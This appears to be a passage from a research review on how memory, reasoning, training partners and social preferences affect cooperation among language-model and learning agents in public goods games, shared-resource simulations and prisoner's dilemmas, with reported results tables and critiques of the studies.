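| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |

The prompts in the last two columns were equally long, so the content of the record mattered, and the models were not simply failing to cope with long prompts. All five models also cooperated more with the long, mostly invented record than with two real rounds alone. A long record therefore seems to reinforce whatever behaviour it contains.

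The invented record both removed evidence of defection and added dozens of examples of cooperation to imitate. A variant in the traveller's dilemma partly separates these effects by mixing invented rounds of full cooperation with invented rounds of full defection. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 42% of rounds after a purely cooperative record but only 3% after a mixed one. Gemma-3-12B still cooperated in 94% of rounds after the mixed record, compared with only 35% after its real one. Visible defections are therefore enough to stop some, but not all, models from cooperating.

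The researchers tested invented records only in two-player games. In a real group, such a record could also harm the agent that holds it, because an agent that believed everyone had always contributed could keep contributing while another member free-rides.

### Long and short memories in the same group

Another test put agents with two rounds of history and agents with 80 into the same public goods game. They lived through the same events, so any difference between them had to come from how much they could see. The average contribution rate of the whole group was:

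| Members who saw 80 rounds | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-4-Scout-17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 76.3% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
| One | 28.2% | 61.8% | 59.4% | 88.7% |
| Two | 15.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 90.1% |
| All three | 21.2% | 50.8% | 50.7% | 45.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents with long memories spread distrust to the others. The results for the GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B groups broadly fit that conclusion. The Llama-4-Scout-17B results contradict it, because those groups cooperated slightly more when one or two members had long memories and much less only when all three did. Llama-3.3-70B agents almost always contributed, whatever the mix of long and short memories.

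Three runs per condition are also too few for precise comparisons. Groups in which every GPT-OSS-20B agent saw 80 rounds contributed 5.2% of the time in the main experiment and 21.2% here, although the conditions should have been the same.

When two GPT-OSS-20B agents had long memories and the third had a short one, the third contributed in 37.7% of rounds and the others in 5.0%. These rates and the rules of the game imply that the short-memory agent earned about 0.86 points per round, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, while the other two earned about 1.19 each. Its short memory made the agent more forgiving but also easy to exploit. If these agents had learned from their rewards, the short-memory agent would have had a reason to stop contributing.

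The trust game gave a similar result, with the short-memory player cooperating 10 to 28 percentage points more often than its partner. This is weaker evidence because the game's payoffs differ between the two roles. One player gets 20 points for exploiting a cooperator, while the other gets 6, which is less than it gets for cooperating. Liu and colleagues report only pairs in which player 1 had the short memory, so some of the gap could be due to the role rather than memory length.

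### Cooperation that does not depend on the record

Liu and colleagues also repeated the games without written reasoning by telling agents to output only their action. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of rounds with written reasoning and in all of them without it. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the decline in cooperation, since agents often use it to list past defections and justify retaliation.

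The public goods game gives less support to this explanation. With 80 rounds of history, removing the reasoning raised Mistral-7B's contributions from 50% to 100% but lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 53% to zero. GPT-OSS-120B's contributions still fell from 80% with two rounds of history to 9% with 80 rounds. GPT-OSS models are trained to reason before they answer, so an instruction not to explain may not have stopped them from reasoning.

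Where cooperation survived without reasoning, it often didn't look like reciprocity. Llama-3.3-70B contributed in every round of the public goods game even when it had no history, so it was not responding to what the others had done. Some results look like quirks of the set-up. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time when it was shown three rounds of history and never with any other history length.

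In the last test, Liu and colleagues changed a model's weights. They collected reasoning from public goods games, used another language model to select about 1,750 examples that focused on the future, and trained Mistral-7B to produce similar text. After training, its contributions in the public goods game with 80 rounds of history rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also improved in the three games it had not trained on, for example from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

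This is strong evidence that a long record need not prevent cooperation, but weaker evidence that thinking about the future is what helped. Although the training examples were not selected by the action taken, 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Training on equally cooperative examples that don't mention the future would help distinguish these explanations. Pairing the trained model with a player that always defects would show whether the model defects in return or keeps cooperating.

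Liu and colleagues support their explanation with a count of words in 378,000 pieces of reasoning. At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the relevant words where cooperation was immune and 34% where it declined. But the forward-looking terms include "mutual benefit" and variants of "maintain cooperation", which agents that are already cooperating will naturally use. The backward-looking terms include "consistently", which agents also use to describe a partner who has always cooperated. The count could therefore reflect the agents' behavior as much as the reasons for it.

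### A crowd that can move away

In a different setting, remembering even a few rounds can reduce cooperation. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a flat surface. At each step, an agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate with everyone nearby in a prisoner's dilemma. With no memory, agents cooperated 90% of the time and gathered in large clusters. With one remembered interaction per neighbour, the cooperation rate fell to 26%. With three, it fell to 8% and most agents scattered.

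This need not conflict with the public goods results, where agents without memory hardly cooperated at all, because Hishiki and colleagues' agents always saw what each neighbour was currently doing. Even those without memory had roughly as much information as one round of history provides. In both studies, agents did well with very recent information and often worse with more.

The simulation also reversed each agent's choice with a probability of 3%. In a cluster where an agent has about 18 neighbours, at least one neighbour defects by accident in roughly 40% of steps. An agent with memory still has a record of that defection after the neighbour has returned to cooperation.

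The decline also depended on the personalities that the researchers gave the agents. Each agent in these runs had randomly assigned personality scores, such as how agreeable or anxious it was. When Hishiki and colleagues left the scores out, cooperation largely survived, which they attribute to Gemini's own cooperative tendency. The same amount of memory can therefore affect the same model very differently, depending on the personality in its prompt.

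### A lake shared by five agents

Agents that share a common-pool resource have to understand the resource as well as each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river for 12 months. The lake works like the Kant-Q fishery and holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, the simulation announces what each one took, and the agents discuss it before the remaining fish double. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses.

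Each agent can again take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If four do so and the fifth takes 20, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the third, which is less than the group's usual catch. Unlike Payne and colleagues' pasture, the lake cannot support even one greedy agent, but its decline is much easier to notice.

Most models failed to sustain the shared resource. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in eight of 15 runs. Several others, including Llama-3-70B, exhausted it in the first month every time. Those agents had no history yet, so a long record of defections cannot explain their failures. In a separate test where models chose a catch alone, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the shared resource for longer. Much of the failure may therefore have come from poor planning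 rather than the conflict between individual and group.

History is even less useful when a single mistake is irreversible. In a common-pool game from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), if all players defect in one round when the stock is full, they destroy the resource permanently and have no later harvest in which to use what they remember.

Piatti and colleagues improved the results with what they call universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also meant that the agents didn't have to calculate the amount themselves. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that most of the benefit came from the number and not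 from the moral principle, so one useful fact in memory can matter more than a long list of past catches.

Silverio also found that some small, newer models could sustain the resource, so the failures of 2024 were partly due to the models of the time. This may also be true of the results of Liu and colleagues, whose seven models date from 2023 to 2025. But newer models do not succeed reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested several in a commons based on GovSim where agents could also govern themselves. In one of its games, runs lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash.

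GovSim's agents talk to one another, so it does not isolate the effect of memory. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, agents overused the resource by 22% more. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version without discussion or the universalisation sentence, in which agents still see every agent's earlier catches. Researchers could vary the length of that record to test directly how memory affects the use of a shared resource.

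### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

If poor planning ruins the lake, better reasoning should help. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models specially trained in reasoning did outperform general models of similar size in GovSim.

A public goods experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite. Groups of seven agents played for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number of them to a pool with a multiplier of 1.6. It could also choose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and one whose members could not. Every agent saw the last five rounds, but the other players' labels changed each round, so it could not track any individual.

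Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed 5.4. About 69% of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, which the researchers count as free riding. None of the four general models ever contributed so little. All the models had histories of the same length, so memory length cannot explain the difference.

More reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle setting and 12.6 at the highest. But at the highest setting, nearly 30% of its contributions counted as free riding. That figure comes from a single run, as do the results for o1-preview.

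An agent can learn to act selfishly from what it remembers, as one o1-mini agent did. In the first round, it joined the group with sanctions, where other members punished it and it ended with a loss of about 11 tokens. It then moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing and did better. By the third round, it was citing this comparison as its reason to avoid sanctions. It remembered the punishment accurately, but it could avoid being punished again by staying out of the group with sanctions, without contributing more.

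The two findings about reasoning are compatible if agents face different obstacles in the two games. In GovSim, an agent has to work out how much the group can take before the stock shrinks, and reasoning helps with that. In a public goods game, the most profitable action in a single round is easy to find, and an agent that finds it may reason no further. GovSim also lets agents negotiate, which the public goods experiment did not. No experiment has varied reasoning, communication and the type of game together, so this explanation is tentative.

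### Overuse with no record to blame

Recent models can also exhaust a resource when they see no history. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. All four agents in a group were copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. The prompt asked each agent to keep its own electricity supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone. Agents saw the current state of the reserve but not its past levels or what the others had done, and they could not communicate.

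The group needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve. All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow by up to 13.75, but drew it down when it could regrow by at most 9.17, although they could have cut their flexible demand or contributed more of their own surplus. In the second case, the reserve was on average 39% to 58% below the level at which it regrows fastest.

The researchers also calculated what purely self-interested agents would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, such agents would keep the reserve at or above its fastest-growing level even in the harshest condition. With a discount factor of 0.90, they would let it fall 58% below that level on average. So selfishness alone did not make the depletion inevitable, and the language models behaved like selfish agents that gave too little weight to the future.

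The same behaviour could come from agents that care about later rounds but misjudge how much the whole group will request. A record of past requests might correct that misjudgement, but it would do little to help agents that barely care about later rounds.

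## Training memory against varied and learning co-players

A recurrent network that learns from reward, unlike a language model, learns about other players only from the partners it meets in training, so those partners largely determine how it learns to use its memory. In two-player games, changing the training partners can turn mutual defection into cooperation without any change to the network.

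### Extortion and shaping

Co-player shaping means acting to change what the other players learn to do. One form is extortion, in which a player gives its partner a reason to cooperate but keeps most of the gain.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If Alice cooperates 80% of the time after Bob cooperates and never after he defects, then Bob averages 0.6 points per round by always cooperating, and Alice averages 1.2. If he always defects, both soon get nothing. The more Bob cooperates, the more he earns, so if he learns from his rewards he will end up cooperating fully, even though Alice always earns twice as much. If she instead cooperated every time after he did, she would be playing tit-for-tat and each would earn 1.

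Suppose Bob adopts Alice's strategy. One of them soon defects without provocation, the other retaliates, and before long both defect permanently. But each could gain by cooperating more. A player loses 1 point by cooperating one extra time, but the other player reciprocates 80% of the time, which gives back 1.6 points on average. Two extortioners that keep learning can therefore push each other towards cooperation.

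### Memory that spans several episodes

To shape a learner, an agent must account for how the learner changes between episodes. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gave some agents a memory long enough to observe these changes. In its prisoner's dilemma, 20 episodes of ten rounds formed one long history. Ordinary independent learners, called naive learners, remembered only the current episode and updated their weights after each one. "Learning-aware" agents had the same kind of recurrent network, but kept their memory for all 200 rounds and updated their weights only at the end.

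A longer memory helps only if training gives an action credit for its effect on the partner's learning. Each naive learner updated its weights from 16 games that it played in parallel. One act of cooperation in one game barely affected the update, but the update then changed the learner's behaviour in all 16. Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient called COALA-PG, which credits each action with

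(1/B) × (reward in the rest of this episode, in this game) + (1/B) × (reward in all later episodes, summed over all B games)

where B is the number of parallel games.

Suppose that cooperating once loses the agent 1 point now but makes the learner slightly more cooperative later, which gains the agent 0.1 points in each of the 16 games. The total gain of 1.6 points exceeds the loss, so the agent benefits from cooperating. A rule that counted later rewards only from the same game would compare a loss of 1 point with a gain of 0.1 and discourage cooperation. An earlier method, M-FOS, makes a similar error because it averages the later rewards over all the games but counts the current reward in full. Agents trained with M-FOS defected from the start, and those trained with the single-game rule did no better.

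Agents trained with COALA-PG only against naive learners learned to extort them. They rarely defected in the early episodes, while the partner was learning to cooperate, then exploited the partner towards the end.

The researchers then trained learning-aware agents in a mixed pool, where 75% of their opponents were naive learners and the rest were other learning-aware agents. The agents received no label showing which kind they were facing. They still extorted the naive learners but cooperated with one another. When the researchers removed the naive learners, cooperation failed. Every game had only two players, although the pool contained many agents.

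Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to two opposing pressures. An agent that always defects against a naive learner misses the chance to teach it to cooperate, so training against naive learners moves the agent from defection towards extortion. Another learning-aware agent doesn't update its weights between episodes, so extorting it brings no quick reward, and cooperating with it earns more. Without the naive learners, nothing moves the agents away from defection.

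The same pattern appeared in a simplified version where every strategy depended only on the previous round and the researchers calculated the effect on the partner's learning exactly. One round is too short for an agent to observe its partner learning, so cooperation in that version came from how training assigned credit and did not require a long memory.

The cooperation result is also less well supported than the extortion result. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reproduced the shaping of naive learners but not the cooperation in the mixed pool, where its recovery measure reached 0.035 and the test required at least 0.5.

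### Sharing the work of cleaning a river

Meulemans and colleagues also tested a longer task, CleanUp-lite, which they adapted from a game for larger groups. Two players share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up. With three or more dirty cells, no apples grow, and every episode starts in that state. Players earn rewards only for picking apples, so each does better if the other cleans. They can also zap each other, which freezes the target for five steps.

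Agents trained with COALA-PG shaped naive partners to zap less and do more than their share of the cleaning, but these partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. When learning-aware agents played each other after training in a mixed pool, they zapped less, divided the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained by the other methods.

The naive learners in the mixed pool started as copies of the learning-aware agents because untrained agents might have needed too many episodes to learn the game. Shaping may therefore be slow when cooperation requires a long sequence of actions. CleanUp-lite also has only two players, so whoever cleans the river still gets about half of the benefit.

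### Random strategies as training partners

COALA-PG needs two classes of agent and a special rule for assigning credit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether varied partners could make both unnecessary. Three members of the team also worked on COALA-PG.

Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the example above. Each learning agent spent half its episodes with another learner and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents could tell which kind of partner they had only from its behaviour. Each agent had a gated recurrent unit with 128 hidden values to keep track of the game.

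The researchers tried two learning methods. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method for independent learners. The second was predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and then favours the actions that turn out best. The researchers gave the PPI networks a head start by first training them on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

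With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then removed one feature of the training at a time, running each version with ten random seeds:

| Training partners | Does the agent know who its partner is? | Result between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Half random strategies, half learners | No | Cooperation |
| Half random strategies, half learners | Yes | Mutual defection |
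| Learners only | No | Mutual defection |

All three versions used recurrent networks, so memory alone was not enough to produce cooperation. Varied partners led to cooperation only when the agents had to use their memory to work out who they were facing.

More information led to a worse outcome because agents no longer had to adapt to their partners during play. An agent that knows its partner's exact strategy can choose the best response without first observing how the partner plays. If it knows that the partner is another learner, it can keep a separate strategy for learners, such as constant defection. An agent without this information has to start every game by testing its partner and adapting to what it finds, which lets other learners influence it.

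The learners-only test isolates the effect of changing partners slightly less well for PPI, because the researchers also replaced the games used for its head start with random sequences of moves. A2C had no head start, so only its partners changed, and it also ended up in mutual defection.

### From inference to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in steps, first training an agent only against random fixed strategies. The agent, a small recurrent network, learned to identify its partner during the game and move to the best response without changing its weights, which is in-context learning. Most random strategies give a player little reason to cooperate. Among the simplest, which respond only to the partner's last move, one in eight reciprocates strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile in this game. The agent therefore has to defect against most partners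 but recognise the exceptions.

Next, the researchers froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Because the frozen agent looked for the best response within each game, its partner could make cooperation look like the best response and still take the larger share. The new agent earned about 0.9 points per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, which is more than the 1 point that mutual cooperation yields.

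Finally, two such extortioners played each other while both kept learning. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and their weight updates then reinforced the change. PPI pairs reached cooperation. A2C pairs also moved towards it at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

Unlike these pairs, A2C agents in the mixed pool kept meeting random strategies, and they cooperated. Continued exposure to varied partners may therefore help preserve cooperation as well as start it. Slow learners played a similar role in Wolfe and Plotkin's population.

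The experiment also limits what we can conclude from the failure on Payne and colleagues' pasture. All ten foragers there started as beginners and learned together, much as in the learners-only version of the experiment. That kind of training also produces defection in pairs, so the failure does not show what LSTM agents could do after training with more varied partners.

The evidence from pairs is also limited. Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, and for A2C they tried several training settings and reported the best result. Their work shows that ordinary learning can lead to cooperation in a mixed pool, but not how often it would with settings chosen in advance. Work with language models has stayed close to this two-player setting. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one shaper plays one naive learner.

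### Why shaping weakens in a group

Alice could extort Bob because she controlled most of what he could gain by cooperating. In the earlier ten-player public goods game with ρ = 3, a lone extortioner can offer each learner at most 0.3 points, whatever its strategy, for a contribution that brings the learner a net loss of 0.7. Leaving aside later rounds, a learner gains from contributing only if at least three co-players respond by contributing too, or at least 33 in a group of a hundred.

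Three shapers acting together could make it worthwhile for a learner to contribute. But once it does, all nine of its co-players gain 0.3, including those who did nothing to persuade it. Each shaper would therefore prefer to leave the shaping to the others. This makes shaping in a group a contribution to a public good, unlike shaping in a pair, where the shaper keeps the whole benefit of changing its partner.

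The learner also has more trouble detecting that a co-player is responding to it. If one of its nine co-players is a shaper and the other eight act independently, the combined contributions of those eight vary about 2.8 times as much as the shaper's, so the learner needs many more rounds to detect the link between its contributions and the shaper's response.

Extending Weis and colleagues' training to groups by adding more random strategies is not easy either. In a two-player game, a strategy that remembers one round has five probabilities. With ten players, it has 1,025 if it depends on who did what, or 21 if it depends only on the player's own last action and the number of others who contributed. An agent would have to work out the strategies of nine co-players at once.

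The agent might also have little reason to learn about its co-players. Suppose that nine random co-players each respond directly to the agent's last action. In a game with ρ = 3, only about 3% of such groups would together respond strongly enough to make contributing worthwhile. If each instead responds in proportion to how many of its co-players contributed, one extra contributor changes each co-player's probability of contributing by at most 1/9, so all nine together add at most one contribution, worth 0.3 points. The agent could then do well by always defecting, which would remove the pressure to use memory that was decisive in pairs.

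A designer could restore that pressure by including groups with many reciprocators, but this would build in much of the cooperation that the agents were supposed to discover. Agents are more likely to learn to cooperate when they can treat each co-player separately, as in one version of Tcaci and Huyck's game, because the steps from inference to cooperation might then work within each pair.

### Uncertainty about friends and rivals

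*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used an earlier method that made agents uncertain about their partners in games with up to five agents. In every training episode, the method divided agents into random teams and gave each agent a random share of its teammates' rewards. The agents received only noisy information about who shared rewards with whom, and some received more reliable information than others. In the tests, each agent received only its own reward and knew this.

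An agent that can't be sure whether another is a friend or a rival has to judge by what the other does, so it has much the same reason to use memory as the agents in Weis and colleagues' mixed pool. Baker's agents all had an LSTM layer, but in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, those trained only on their own rewards always defected. Those trained with random teams cooperated with each other and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. When both players received identical noisy information, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting.

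With more agents, the results depended on the game:

- **Prisoner's dilemma with an audience (three agents).** Two agents played in each round while the third watched. Agents learned to treat a partner according to how it had behaved towards others, even if they had never played it themselves. They did this far from perfectly, and only when they also trained against earlier versions of themselves.
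- **Prisoner's Buddy (five agents).** Each agent could choose a partner. Two agents that chose each other got 2 points each, while an agent whose choice was not returned lost 2. Agents trained only on their own rewards formed no pairs and earned nothing, but those trained with random teams formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode.
- **Oasis (three agents).** There was only enough food for two. Two agents tended to drive the third away, and in some conditions a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths.

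None of these games required everyone to cooperate for a single shared outcome. In the first two, agents dealt with one partner at a time. Like the apple gatherers of Perolat and colleagues, two agents in Oasis prospered by excluding the third.

Baker also tested two group dilemmas on a grid. In Harvest, agents can destroy the apples by picking too many, and in Cleanup they have to clear waste before apples will grow. Agents trained with random teams collected far more than those trained only on their own rewards, but uncertainty about the teams made no difference in these games. The agents may have learned restraint from sharing rewards during training rather than from learning to judge one another. Baker tested only small groups and warned that the method might not scale, because working out which agent's actions led to a reward becomes much harder as groups grow.

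### Advantage Alignment with seven agents

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, took a different approach and built reciprocity into the learning rule. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would get on average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent i's advantage Aᵢ with

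Aᵢ(now) + βγ × (discounted sum of Aᵢ in the past) × (sum of the other agents' advantages now)

where β sets how much weight the other agents receive. If the agent has done better than expected so far, training favours actions that help the others. If it has done worse, training favours actions that hurt them.

Duque and colleagues reported that recurrent agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* did not reproduce that strategy in any of six runs, three with each of two sets of payoffs.

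With more than two players, the problem of collective punishment also arises in the learning rule. The formula's sum of past advantages measures how well the agent has done, but not which co-players were responsible. If one of six co-players has been greedy, training favours actions that hurt the six as a group.

Duque and colleagues tested the method with seven agents in Commons Harvest, an apple-gathering game similar to that of Perolat and colleagues. Each agent saw only its surroundings and used a Transformer that covered at most the last 30 steps. During training, five copies of the current agent played with two earlier versions, so partners varied here too. In the final test, five copies played with two exploiters that had learned to take as many apples as they could.

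The researchers scored the average harvest of the five copies on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a strong selfish baseline gets 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63. Proximal policy optimisation, the standard method it builds on, scored 0.94, and the same method with summed rewards scored 0.39. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so they show what a method can achieve but not how it usually performs.

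The high score also came partly from exclusion. With β = 1, which gave the best score, agents guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached and ate its apples with moderate restraint. With β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. With β = 2, most runs produced agents that moved between bushes and ate only some of the apples on each. This last behaviour is closer to voluntary restraint, but it did not do best against exploiters.

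### Ten agents without recurrent memory

The largest of these experiments used no recurrent memory. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy that runs for 100 years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Everyone benefits when the risk falls, but the company that pays to reduce it loses profit. This hardly created a dilemma in the original simulation, so the researchers made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective.

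With five companies and three investors, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary selfish training, even when the selfish investors received extra rewards for funding greener companies. When the number of agents varied but the starting capital stayed the same, Advantage Alignment continued to do well with up to ten agents. Agents trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards stopped finding good policies once there were more than four.

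The researchers suggest that it became harder to tell whose action caused which result. This makes it more plausible that groups on the pasture would struggle even without selfish incentives.

It is less clear how much of the success came from reciprocity. Early in training, an agent improves faster than its estimates of future reward adjust, so its actions keep turning out better than expected. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, and the formula favours helping the others whatever they have done. Duque and colleagues show that this can make early training resemble training on summed rewards, and that the effect fades as the estimates catch up. They believe the effect keeps agents from settling into defection at the start. All the companies also shared one network, and all the investors shared another, so no company could learn to free-ride while the others learned to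 pay.

### Does varied training count as memory alone?

These methods add quite different things to an agent's memory:

| Training method | Most players in one game | Memory | What training adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weis and colleagues, A2C | 2 | Recurrent | Random fixed partners |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 2 | Recurrent, over several episodes | Naive learners and credit for changing them |
| Baker | 5 in Prisoner's Buddy | Recurrent | Random sharing of rewards |
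| Advantage Alignment, Commons Harvest | 7 | Transformer | Other agents' advantages |
| Advantage Alignment, investment | 10 | None | Other agents' advantages and shared networks |

Weis and colleagues' A2C agents come closest to relying on memory alone. If "memory alone" describes only what is inside the agent, they qualify and show that recurrent memory can be enough for two players.

But the designer still chose the agents' co-players, and the same agents defected when they trained only against each other. If "memory alone" means that learners with memory will learn to cooperate without outside help, the ablations are evidence against it even for pairs. A mixed population can occur naturally, since people and animals meet varied partners without anyone arranging it. But it is still a condition beyond memory, and it is absent from experiments that put identical beginners together.

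The other methods depart further from memory alone. Baker changed the agents' rewards during training, though not in the tests. Advantage Alignment trains each agent using estimates of what the others gain, which an independent learner would not have. Only these methods have results with more than two players, so there is still no clear case of a group learning to cooperate from memory and varied partners alone.

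Researchers could train a single LSTM agent in many different groups on the pasture. Some co-players would need to take more when others took more and take less when others held back, because co-players with fixed thresholds would never reward restraint. Researchers could then test whether ten agents trained this way can sustain the pasture when they play only with each other.

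## Changing what agents value or can observe

A designer can change what an agent values, or what it can observe about the others, instead of varying its partners. Each agent still learns independently from its own experience. Unlike training with varied partners alone, these methods have produced cooperation in groups of five or more that share one outcome.

### Envy and guilt as part of the reward

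In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled people who dislike unequal outcomes, whether they come out behind or ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave this preference to learning agents. In a group of n, agent i tries to maximise

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

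where rᵢ is its own reward and the sums run over every other agent j. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others are ahead of it, and the β term lowers it when the agent is ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms as simple models of envy and guilt.

In the earlier ten-player public goods game with ρ = 3, a player who defects while the other nine contribute gets 3.7 instead of 3.0, but ends the round 1 point ahead of everyone else. Guilt subtracts β from this player's reward, so the player gains nothing by defecting if β is at least 0.7. A player who contributes while everyone else defects still gets 0.3 instead of 1, and envy makes that outcome worse. Guilt therefore removes greed but not fear, which turns the game into a kind of Stag Hunt. With β = 1 and no envy, a player does best to contribute if at least seven of the other nine do.

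Inequity aversion gives a player a reason to contribute when it predicts that the others will, as in any Stag Hunt. This makes memory more useful than in the original game, although memory cannot provide that reason itself.

In a game that unfolds over many steps, agents receive their rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals, which fade over time:

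eⱼ(t) = γλeⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

The designer chooses λ, which sets how fast old rewards fade. Agents could also observe everyone's running total. This total is a simple memory, but the designer builds it into the reward.

It also explains how a very small amount of guilt can matter. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If the total keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next, guilt over an apple that nobody else matches takes 0.05 points from an agent at first but about 1 point in the long run, as much as the apple was worth.

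The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Success in Cleanup depends on unrewarded work to clear waste from a river, and success in Harvest depends on restraint in picking apples. Agents can fine one another with a beam in either game. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both.

Guilt, but not envy, raised the group's harvest in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped only a little. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it, because envious agents fined those who took too many apples. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to timing. Overharvesting hurts the group much later, but guilt and fines come almost at once, so an agent can learn from them without connecting an action to its distant consequences.

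### Judging others by one's own rewards

Outside a simulation, an agent can rarely observe other agents' rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) therefore had each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. During training, the agent also receives the other agents' observations and actions, and uses the same predictor to estimate their rewards. If it has learned that eating an apple brings it 1 point, it estimates that another agent also gets 1 point for eating one. This estimate is accurate only if both agents get the same reward for the same events.

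The agents used these estimates in several kinds of social preference, including inequity aversion and benevolence, which counts the others' average outcome as a benefit. The inequity-averse agents also looked ahead, adding an estimate of what each of the others could expect to earn next.

The researchers tested the agents in Cleanup, in a version of Harvest called Commons Harvest, and in Escape Room. In Escape Room, each agent can stay put, pull a lever at a cost of 1 point, or stand at a door. If at least half the agents pull the lever in the same step, the door opens and everyone standing at it gets 10 points. Five agents do best when three pull and two leave, which earns the group 17 points. These were the average group totals over eight runs:

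| Agents | Escape Room (5 agents) | Cleanup (5 agents) | Poorest agent in Cleanup | Commons Harvest (7 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |

Agents that cared about one another could cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did even better with estimated rewards than with true ones. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make a cleaner look worse off than it is, because a total of past rewards leaves out the apples that its work will soon produce. The agents using estimates also had a look-ahead that accounts for these future apples, and adding it roughly doubled the group's harvest. The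 agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, so it may explain the difference better than the estimates do.

The largest harvest in the Cleanup column came from benevolent agents with true rewards, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimates harvested about 12% less but shared both the apples and the cleaning fairly evenly.

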